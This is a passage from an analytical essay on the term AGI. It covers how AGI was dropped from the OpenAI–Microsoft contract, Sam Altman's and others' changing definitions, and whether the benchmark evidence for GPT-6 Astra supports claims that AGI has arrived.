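It is much less clear whether AGI was ever a condition of Amazon's investment. Two days before the investment was announced, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the later $35 billion might depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or listing its shares, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Amazon confirmed the listing condition in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. It disclosed that it would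 have to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI listed or met "specified milestones", but blacked out the definition of the milestones.

GeekWire took Altman's remark to CNBC (2026) that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that AGI was not among the conditions in Amazon's contract. The remark doesn't settle the matter, because a deal could require a payment at AGI without ending there. In any case, Amazon was free to buy the shares early, and it did so although OpenAI had neither gone public nor met the milestones. There is no proof that the contract had an AGI condition, and such a condition would not have affected the payment.

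The need for cloud partners explains why exclusivity ended, but the desire for certainty better explains why the payments stopped depending on AGI. The companies could have opened OpenAI's products to every cloud and still let the revenue share end when a panel verified AGI. In the CNBC interview, Altman called AGI "a near term thing now", and under the old terms, verified AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of revenue.

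To illustrate how much could have been at stake, suppose that OpenAI's revenue was $40 billion in 2026 and rose by $20 billion a year, to $120 billion in 2030. These figures and the cap are invented, and the companies have not disclosed the cap's real size.

| Terms | What OpenAI would owe for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 terms, no AGI before 2031 | $80 billion |
| October 2025 terms, panel verifies AGI at the end of 2027 | $20 billion |
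| April 2026 terms, with a cap of $50 billion | $50 billion |

Under the October terms, the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft would have varied by a factor of four depending on the decision of a panel with no published criteria. The April terms replace this with a figure both companies can budget for. Microsoft no longer risks losing most of the money if AGI is declared early, and OpenAI no longer risks paying 20% of its fast-growing revenue without limit. Nusca described the wider deal as giving OpenAI flexibility and Microsoft certainty, though the cap also gave OpenAI some certainty.

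Microsoft also had reasons to want OpenAI financially healthy. Its backlog of cloud orders was $625 billion, and Foley reported that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $280 billion. A customer with commitments that large is less risky if other investors are funding it. Wes Miller, an analyst she quoted, thought the looser terms might also ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

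A possible share listing may have added some pressure to end the clause. Field noted that OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public, and Altman had told CNBC in February that the company was open to it "at the right time". A company selling shares has to describe its important contracts and their risks. OpenAI would probably have found it awkward to tell investors that a fifth of its revenue went to Microsoft until unnamed experts decided, using an unpublished definition, that it had reached AGI. This evidence is circumstantial, and no one involved has publicly said that the listing was the reason.

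Doubt that anyone could verify AGI is the weakest explanation for why the companies gave up the panel when they did, in April. The doubt was reasonable, and Altman told CNBC that people had come to define AGI "in different ways". But people had disagreed about the definition since 2019, and both companies had reaffirmed the process in February. They may not have believed in it even then, since that statement was meant to reassure Microsoft's shareholders and customers that the Amazon deal changed nothing. The difficulty of verifying AGI probably explains why neither company fought to keep the panel.

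OpenAI probably didn't drop the clause to escape a test it expected to fail, because its financial incentives pointed the other way. Under the published terms, it lost nothing by never declaring AGI, and a successful declaration would have ended both Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share. In April it gave up that option in exchange for an end to exclusivity and a cap on payments, which looks like an ordinary trade. The public still lost the panel, the only arrangement under which outsiders would have had to examine a claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Field pointed out that OpenAI might now never have to announce that it had reached the milestone. It could also announce it at any time without convincing Microsoft or a panel.

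## The case for dropping the word AGI

By April 2026, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI, Sam Altman had been complaining about the word for nearly a year and a half. During that time he also said that AGI was near, that OpenAI had basically built it, and that it had already gone by. Each complaint is reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with these claims, because if the word is too vague to be useful, it is also too vague to support an announcement that AGI is near or has been built.

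### Altman's statements in order

At the FinRegLab AI Symposium in November 2024, Altman said that OpenAI now preferred to talk about levels of progress. Asking whether a system was AGI "became too coarse as we get closer", he said (quoted in CNBC, 2025). In early December, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, he predicted that the world would go on "in mostly the same way" after AGI, and that there would be a long continuation from there to superintelligence. The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024) also reported a rumour that OpenAI planned to combine its language models and declare the result to be AGI.

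In a clip posted on 20 December 2024, Altman called AGI a "less useful term". Some people would apply it to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, while others reserved it for true superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"*.

Two weeks later Altman was more confident about building AGI and more dismissive of the term. In January 2025 he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", as quoted in Goldman (2025), *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January, he said AGI had "become a very sloppy term". Marketing AI Institute noted that the two statements left some observers unsure how OpenAI defined AGI. In the same interview Altman said that a new model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with a pass mark of 85%. PYMNTS reported this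 under the headline *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, which equated passing one test with reaching AGI and so supports his point that the term is used sloppily.

A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" but defined it as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This standard is much easier to meet than the charter's. It requires only human-level performance, replaces "most economically valuable work" with "many fields", and drops the autonomy requirement. A closely supervised system that matched people in medicine, law and programming would meet Altman's definition but not, on any reasonable reading, the charter's.

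In a footnote to the essay, Altman wrote that by using the term AGI, OpenAI did not intend "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" that governed its relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly and blamed it on journalists looking for clicks. The footnote was sensible, since Microsoft's rights depended on the term, but it also confirmed that OpenAI had one definition for its readers and another for its largest investor.

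In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, CNBC asked Altman whether the model brought AGI closer. He answered, "I think it's not a super useful term." He considered defining AGI as AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, but objected that the nature of work keeps changing. CNBC also reported that he admitted GPT-5 fell short of his own definition because it could not keep learning on its own.

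OpenAI still used the term AGI on the October 2025 livestream where Altman said he would not try to satisfy everyone with a definition. According to The Decoder, the company described its goal as a "personal AGI", an assistant connected to ChatGPT, a web browser and future devices.

In December, Altman said of AGI on the Big Technology Podcast, "We never defined that", and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as adding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". This is hard to reconcile with what he had said in August, unless OpenAI's models had since gained the ability to learn continuously.

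Altman then went back to describing AGI as something in the future. In February 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He now thought AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. That same month he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", as reported in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). In July, on the podcast Invest Like The Best, he said AGI was very near and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold, according to Long Yue in Wallstreetcn. On another podcast that month he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). The singularity usually means the point at which AI advances too quickly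 for people to predict what follows, and most people would expect it to come after AGI.

Altman criticized the word most harshly on 1 September 2026, in the launch episode of the Sources podcast. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". When the host asked how much a declaration of AGI would matter, he said it wouldn't, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", as quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

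Most of these statements are consistent if AGI covers a wide range of abilities and current models fall somewhere inside that range. AGI is then near, here or past depending on which end of the range one has in mind. Their order is still strange. Altman said in December that AGI had gone by, in February that it needed several breakthroughs, and in July that it was very near. Unless he kept changing his mind about the models, he was switching between definitions without saying so.

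Goldman names the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as one of the biggest reasons the industry stopped talking about AGI in August 2025. Altman's objection to the word that month is less likely to have been an excuse for the launch, because he had made the same objection nine months earlier, when OpenAI's reasoning models were doing well.

### What the companies offered instead

OpenAI's five levels were the most serious attempt at a replacement. They are chatbots (Level 1), human-level problem solving (Level 2), agents (Level 3), AI that helps with invention (Level 4) and AI that can do an organisation's work (Level 5). In July 2024 OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman described Level 2 at the time as solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. By December, Altman was saying that o1 had reached Level 2.

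Level 2 is easier to check than the charter definition, because one can give the model and some people with doctorates the same problems. Level 5 is at least as hard to check as that definition, because OpenAI didn't explain whether it meant an organisation like a florist's shop or one like a ministry of finance. The levels are also numbered as if they will arrive in order, although a model might well help chemists invent things before anyone could trust it to book their travel. OpenAI was the only judge of whether a level had been reached. Altman admitted in the Bloomberg interview that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", so the levels made the argument more specific but didn't settle when AGI would arrive.

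A published standard might have fixed some of this. OpenAI's researchers wrote a paper on measuring AI progress, known as "Five Levels", but the company did not publish it. Wired reported on an internal debate over whether publishing it could make it harder for OpenAI to declare that it had achieved AGI, according to Goldman. The paper may have stayed unpublished for other reasons. Still, a scale is supposed to rule out some declarations, and the reported worry makes sense only if a clear scale would have ruled out some that a vague one allowed.

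OpenAI had once expected AGI to come as a sudden break, but in March 2025 it placed the first AGI somewhere along "a series of systems of increasing usefulness", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. This is probably a more accurate picture of how the technology develops. It also has a practical advantage, since a company that expects no single big moment has to take precautions with every release. But it's much harder to check than a milestone, because it sets no test for whether AGI has been reached and no deadline that a company could miss.

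In February 2025, Satya Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim it has reached AGI, and preferred his test of 10% economic growth a year. That is by far the easiest of these standards to check, because statistical offices publish growth figures and AI companies don't control them. People would also notice growth that fast, since an economy growing at 10% doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. But growth measures the effects of AI, and only after they have happened, so a very capable system that regulators kept off the market would add almost nothing to it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, relays a more basic doubt: some of the people who have thought hardest about the question expect that AI could transform the world without producing extraordinary economic statistics. She prefers physical signs, such as civilisation's energy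 output growing tenfold every year.

A year later, Nadella still would not say that AGI had been achieved. He told Forbes that it was quite far off and that it was not for him or Altman to declare, according to iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has long disliked the term AGI and speaks instead of "powerful AI", which he said could arrive by 2027. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. This is somewhat easier to check than the charter definition, because one can observe whether a system works alone for a week, and the forecast has a date. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is no more precise than "generally smarter than humans", but it is more demanding, so a company would find it harder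 to claim early.

Superintelligence is the most popular replacement. Announcing a data centre project with Altman at the White House in January 2025, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon but that "after that, that's not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would follow. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, committing his company to "building full general intelligence" while admitting that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. In 2025 Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft is also pursuing superintelligence, under Mustafa Suleyman, who says it must serve people. Altman told Sources that OpenAI's staff talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

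The new word, "superintelligence", already has several meanings. Toner uses it for AI that is far smarter than people in most or all ways. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has required only that systems be smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions. Daniel Saks, who runs the AI company Landbase, expects superhuman systems for particular fields. Goldman calls these domain-specific "superintelligences", a standard that chess programs have met since the late 1990s.

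Altman offered a more concrete definition on the Big Technology Podcast. A superintelligent system would do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person, even one with AI's help. This is stricter than it looks, because a president who followed all of the system's advice would do exactly as well as the system. The system could beat every assisted president only if even the best of them made things worse by overruling it. The definition is clear but would be extremely hard to check, since nobody can run the same presidency twice. A laboratory would be the easiest of the three to test, though a fair comparison would still take years.

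### Leaders who kept the word

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still uses the term AGI, which he defines as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". The company itself has used the weaker phrase "most cognitive tasks".

Because Hassabis's definition requires "all" human mental abilities, a sceptic can refute a claim of AGI by finding one ordinary ability that the system lacks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, took this approach with GPT-6 Astra. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and the model couldn't. Such failures would prove very little under a "most" standard.

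No one could confirm that a system has all human cognitive abilities, because there is no complete list of them. People could only keep looking for failures until they gave up. A strict definition can also be as convenient as a loose one. It lets Google deny that a rival has reached AGI, and it hasn't stopped Hassabis from telling reporters that the world is "on the cusp" of it.

### Toner's argument

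Toner makes the best case for dropping the word, and she has no obvious reason to help Altman. She was on the OpenAI board that dismissed him in November 2023 and, according to PYMNTS, later said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

In a 2026 newsletter essay, Toner begins with the many definitions of AGI in use. They differ on whether AGI must match people or surpass them, whether it must do so at all tasks or only mental ones, and whether the measure is valuable work or the ability to learn. These differences hardly mattered for a long time. When researchers began using the term in the early 2000s, each AI system could do only one thing, such as filter spam or recognise handwritten postcodes, so a "general" system was obviously something different. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away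 but has no clear edge from inside.

The differences between the definitions matter because AI's abilities are very uneven, or "jagged", so a system can meet some definitions well before others. If AI developed the way people do, from preschooler to student to expert, a system would meet them all at about the same time. The table uses invented dates to show the effect.

| Ability | Year AI matches people, even progress | Year AI matches people, jagged progress |
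|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 2029 | 2025 |
| Answering medical questions | 2030 | 2026 |
| Running a month-long project | 2030 | 2031 |
| Learning a new job from experience | 2031 | 2036 |
| Repairing a boiler | 2031 | 2042 |

If progress is even, AI can do most of these things in 2030 and all of them in 2031, so choosing between "most" and "all" changes the date by only one year. If progress is jagged, the dates are 2031 and 2042. A definition limited to mental work would probably leave out the boiler, which makes the date 2036. People may then use the same word for three very different forecasts without noticing that they disagree.

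Toner cites as evidence that this has already happened that serious people announced AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She would have retired the word in 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in a way earlier systems were not, though it was below human level at most things.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, arguing that people don't have general intelligence either, because some abilities work against each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* she calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Toner's argument doesn't depend on Gopnik's claim. Even if people do have general intelligence,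 an AI system's strong performance on one task is much weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

Toner's advice to anyone predicting a great change is to name the development that would cause it:

- fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve at an accelerating rate
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips
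- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason

These are more specific than AGI, but some would be much easier to recognise than others. Chips and power stations are visible, whereas there is no accepted test for consciousness.

For AI far beyond today's, she suggests the word "superintelligence", which is also vague but still useful because it refers to something distant. But Altman told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and if companies start announcing superintelligence on that basis, her objection to "AGI" will apply to "superintelligence" too.

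### A promise that outsiders could check

The main reply to Altman is that OpenAI has already benefited from using the word. Its sales chief called her team "AGI Sherpas". In a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Brian Merchant described AGI as a driver of investment and sales and a tool for marketing and recruitment. Microsoft's rights also depended on the word for almost seven years. OpenAI has raised billions of dollars by promising AGI, so it can't fairly call the promise meaningless when people ask whether it has kept it.

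Hanna and Bender go further, arguing that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them and that the vagueness helps companies avoid accountability. If so, companies never promised much by using the word, and the public would lose little if they dropped it. It's difficult to argue both that the term was always empty and that companies break a commitment by abandoning it.

The charter definition was probably too loose to establish exactly when OpenAI had built AGI, but people could use it to tell when OpenAI hadn't. Nobody could seriously have argued in 2019 that OpenAI's systems outperformed people at most valuable work. Altman's personal requirement of continuous learning was clearer, and he used it in August 2025 to admit that GPT-5 was not AGI. A company that describes progress as a "continuous ramp" has no similar way to admit that a model falls short, because every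 new model is further along the ramp.

Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is a marketing term but thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI's valuations don't clearly support this. Investors valued the company at $300 billion around the time Altman called the term not super useful, and at more than $852 billion by September 2026. They may have been paying for revenue or for superintelligence, but Altman's complaints about AGI evidently didn't deter them.

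Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, suspects a political motive. He told Goldman that calling the term useless helps OpenAI avoid regulation, and compared Altman to a cocaine dealer who says it's unclear whether cocaine is a drug. But legislators can regulate dangerous capabilities without mentioning AGI, which weakens his charge. "Superintelligence" also sounds more alarming than "AGI", so it is an odd choice for someone trying to reassure legislators.

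Toner's proposal shows that a company could drop the word without abandoning the promise attached to it, by replacing the word with a milestone that is at least as easy to check. OpenAI's dated goals for automated research partly do this. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, wants a stricter rule requiring AI companies to declare how each new product measures up to globally agreed metrics. No such metrics exist for AGI, and Altman's objections to the word would have been a good reason for OpenAI to propose some.

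## Declaring AGI without a test in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Altman had called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and possibly to Astra itself, according to Information Age. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

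### What Brockman claimed

Brockman's most direct statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). He left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

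When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has declared AGI. Franzen wrote that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI. But OpenAI's official account did not use the term, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and lists test scores.

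Brockman supplied only one of the six parts of a milestone, the date. He didn't specify a task or a measure, and he left each reader to judge whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI was much more exact about a different threshold that week. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The remark about AGI had no consequences, but the cybersecurity rating led OpenAI to slow the release for extra safety testing and limit the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

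In April 2026, Brockman estimated that OpenAI was 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI. He may have moved to "we're there" within five months because Astra was so good, because he had adopted a more generous definition, or both. We can't tell which from the percentages, because there is no scale for measuring progress toward AGI, but they do show that in the spring he thought something substantial was still missing.

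Brockman spoke 129 days after OpenAI and Microsoft amended the contract under which a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel. The timing alone doesn't establish a motive, though it looks suspicious. OpenAI could only launch Astra once it was ready. Altman had also said in December 2025, when the panel was still part of the contract, that OpenAI had built AGIs, so the contract evidently hadn't stopped executives from making such claims. The amendment probably did more to remove the consequences of these claims than to cause them.

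### Huang's two declarations

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, twice declared in 2026 that AGI had been achieved. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI", but then seemed to walk the claim back slightly, according to Field's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'*. He argued that AI could now innovate, find customers and manage teams well enough to build a $1 billion company, according to Rallies' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Declares AGI Achieved, Expects Billion-Dollar AI Apps*. He also cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

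This was at least a kind of test, because people can check whether an AI system has built such a company. But the companies Huang had in mind were hypothetical. Even a real one would prove little about whether AI can do most work, since an app can become valuable through luck and good timing.

On 6 September Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. This time he gave no definition, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* noted. He mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, but the size of a training run is not evidence of what the model can do. The post is also hard to reconcile with his declaration in March that AGI already existed.

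Huang has a large financial interest in the claim. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". This doesn't make Huang wrong, but he offered no argument in September, so his post adds almost nothing to Brockman's claim. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the stock market didn't react.

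### What the benchmark scores establish

The best evidence for Brockman's claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation, which organizes the test, had about 500 members of the public play the same games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

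Those comparisons come from the more favourable of two setups, which uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra scored 99.9% this way, for about $19,000, and 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard setup, which gives every company's model the same simple interface, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 62.7% in that setup, for about $26,000. (Fortune (2026) gives 66%, but ARC Prize's own table has the lower figure.)

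ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games in the standard setup. There is also a case for the setup with the adapter, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves, and a person who had to rely on written notes would probably do worse too. The adapter used features available to any developer, and OpenAI disclosed it in a footnote.

The comparison with older models is more misleading. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. It also reports that Nvidia had written software that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a near-perfect score with extra software counts as AGI, Huang's own company, Nvidia,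 had already reached it with an Anthropic model. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where Sol had scored 83.0%. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, and reported the best score at any level of effort. The company later edited several numbers in the launch post. It changed the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, according to Fortune's comparison of archived copies, which The Next Web described. Astra was ahead in every version, but the size of its lead changed.

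Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. This is more impressive than a test score because there was no known proof to copy, but research mathematics makes up very little of the economy.

Astra's gains over Sol were uneven:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Learning unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
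| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

If Astra was the first AGI, the threshold lay between two models that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored almost equally. Brockman could reasonably answer that the average score hides the differences that matter, and that learning unfamiliar tasks is closer to general intelligence than anything else in the table. That would be a good argument, but the charter's definition of AGI is about work rather than learning.

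### OpenAI's missing score on its own test of work

OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, is the closest thing the company has to a test of its own definition of AGI. But the launch post gives no GDPval score for Astra, which TechRepublic called "an odd omission".

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason to leave out GDPval, since a test that many models nearly pass is not very informative. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI models were already near human level in 2025 on GDPval's tasks, such as writing, web search and administrative work. But OpenAI didn't leave out every test of that kind. It included GPQA Diamond, a science test on which every model in its table scored between 92% and 97%.

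A less flattering possibility is that Astra did worse than expected. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis found Astra scored roughly 80 points below its predecessor on an economically weighted set of tasks. The points are Elo ratings, which come from comparing two models' work side by side. On the usual scale, an 80-point gap means that judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time. The tasks may have been GDPval-AA, a test in Artificial Analysis's index that appears to be the firm's own version of GDPval. This result doesn't establish how Astra would have scored on OpenAI's own test, or why OpenAI left that test out.

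### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures paid work more directly. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

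An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Trained human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest figures are in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model the company announced on 9 November 2026:

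| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |

The last column gives the number of projects that fits each percentage. Anthropic has an interest in a low score for its main rival, but its table also puts Astra ahead of Anthropic's own Fable 5.1. Astra's score means it failed to match the professional on about four out of five projects. If "most" means more than half, even Fable 5.2 would have needed to match the professional on another 22 projects.

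The index excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and anything whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end software development, which was hard to assess on its testing platform. The final projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace used for the index. Including work such as nursing and plumbing would lower Astra's score, while including more programming would probably raise it.

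Even for the work it covers, the automation rate can't show whether AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", because it gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 architectural model. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so those 120 projects are worth at most $24,000 out of a total of more than $140,000. An AI that completed only those projects would score 50% but earn at most about 17% of the money. The index has a separate measure for dollars earned, but Anthropic's table gives only the automation rate.

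It's also unclear what score a person would get. The human version of each project is past work that a professional chose to submit as a sample. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse, so an AI could be better than the typical freelancer well before it reached 100%. But the index counts ties as successes, while the charter requires AI to outperform people.

In July the Center for AI Safety allowed each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work, which improved the results. It set a budget of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because at Fable 5's higher prices a $50 limit would have cut off too many projects. Astra might score higher with a larger budget or better software around it.

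The choice of judge can change the result even more. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI system instead of human evaluators, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, almost three times the 6.25% it had received from people. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and didn't match its crude 3D model, which an evaluator would notice only by opening the 3D file. A company that graded its own model with an automated judge could therefore come much closer to "most" without improving the model.

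### Astra and the charter definition

Astra is more autonomous than earlier models, but OpenAI designed it to work with human oversight. According to the launch post, it fills in routine details on its own and "waits for your input on consequential decisions". OpenAI's safety systems can also pause a task until the user reviews it. These precautions are sensible, and a model could be able to work alone even if its maker doesn't permit it. Still, a system that leaves every consequential decision to its user is "highly autonomous" only on a generous reading.

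Astra clearly outperforms nearly everyone at some kinds of valuable work, including parts of mathematics and computer security, but the evidence doesn't show this for most kinds. It scored well below half on the Remote Labor Index, the only index here that compares finished, paid projects with professionals' work. The claim would be even harder to support if physical work counted, since Astra scored 29.8% on simulated robotics tasks in Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI's published evidence doesn't establish that Astra met the charter definition, and the Remote Labor Index is fairly good evidence that it did not.

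The claim that Astra is AGI is easier to defend under OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web reported that Brockman used this definition, though it wrongly attributed the wording to the charter. Astra learned new games more efficiently than the typical person who took the test, and it helped improve a bound on prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on for years. Someone could reasonably call that smarter. Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on which of the two definitions is used, and Brockman left that choice to his audience.

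### The experts' objections and a reply

AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out much of human intelligence. He told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. This is a good objection to treating one score as proof, but it doesn't rule out using a set of tests, such as those Hendrycks and colleagues used to score ten mental abilities.

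Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter definition contains a value judgement. "Generally smarter" leaves open which humans are being compared, at what, and with which tools. Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That reason supports only the conclusion that nobody can know, so it is equally a problem for anyone who is confident that Astra isn't AGI.

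ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world is much messier. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before it knew Astra's result, it had already warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

Gary Marcus, the AI critic, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester. Forrester partly blamed Marcus for the confusion, because he had helped develop one definition of AGI and then argued from a list of ten requirements, some of which look more suited to superintelligence.

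The best reply to these critics is that many people would have called Astra AGI by the standards of a decade ago. Altman came close to this argument two days before the launch, when he said on the Sources podcast that many people would look at current models and conclude, "Okay, it's there." The definition in Goertzel's book stressed the ability to learn, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 tests, and Astra did better on it than the typical person. In 2016, a system that could also prove new theorems, fill out a tax return and build a 3D game from spoken instructions would have amazed almost everyone in the field. Critics who keep adding requirements should explain why the old ones were wrong.

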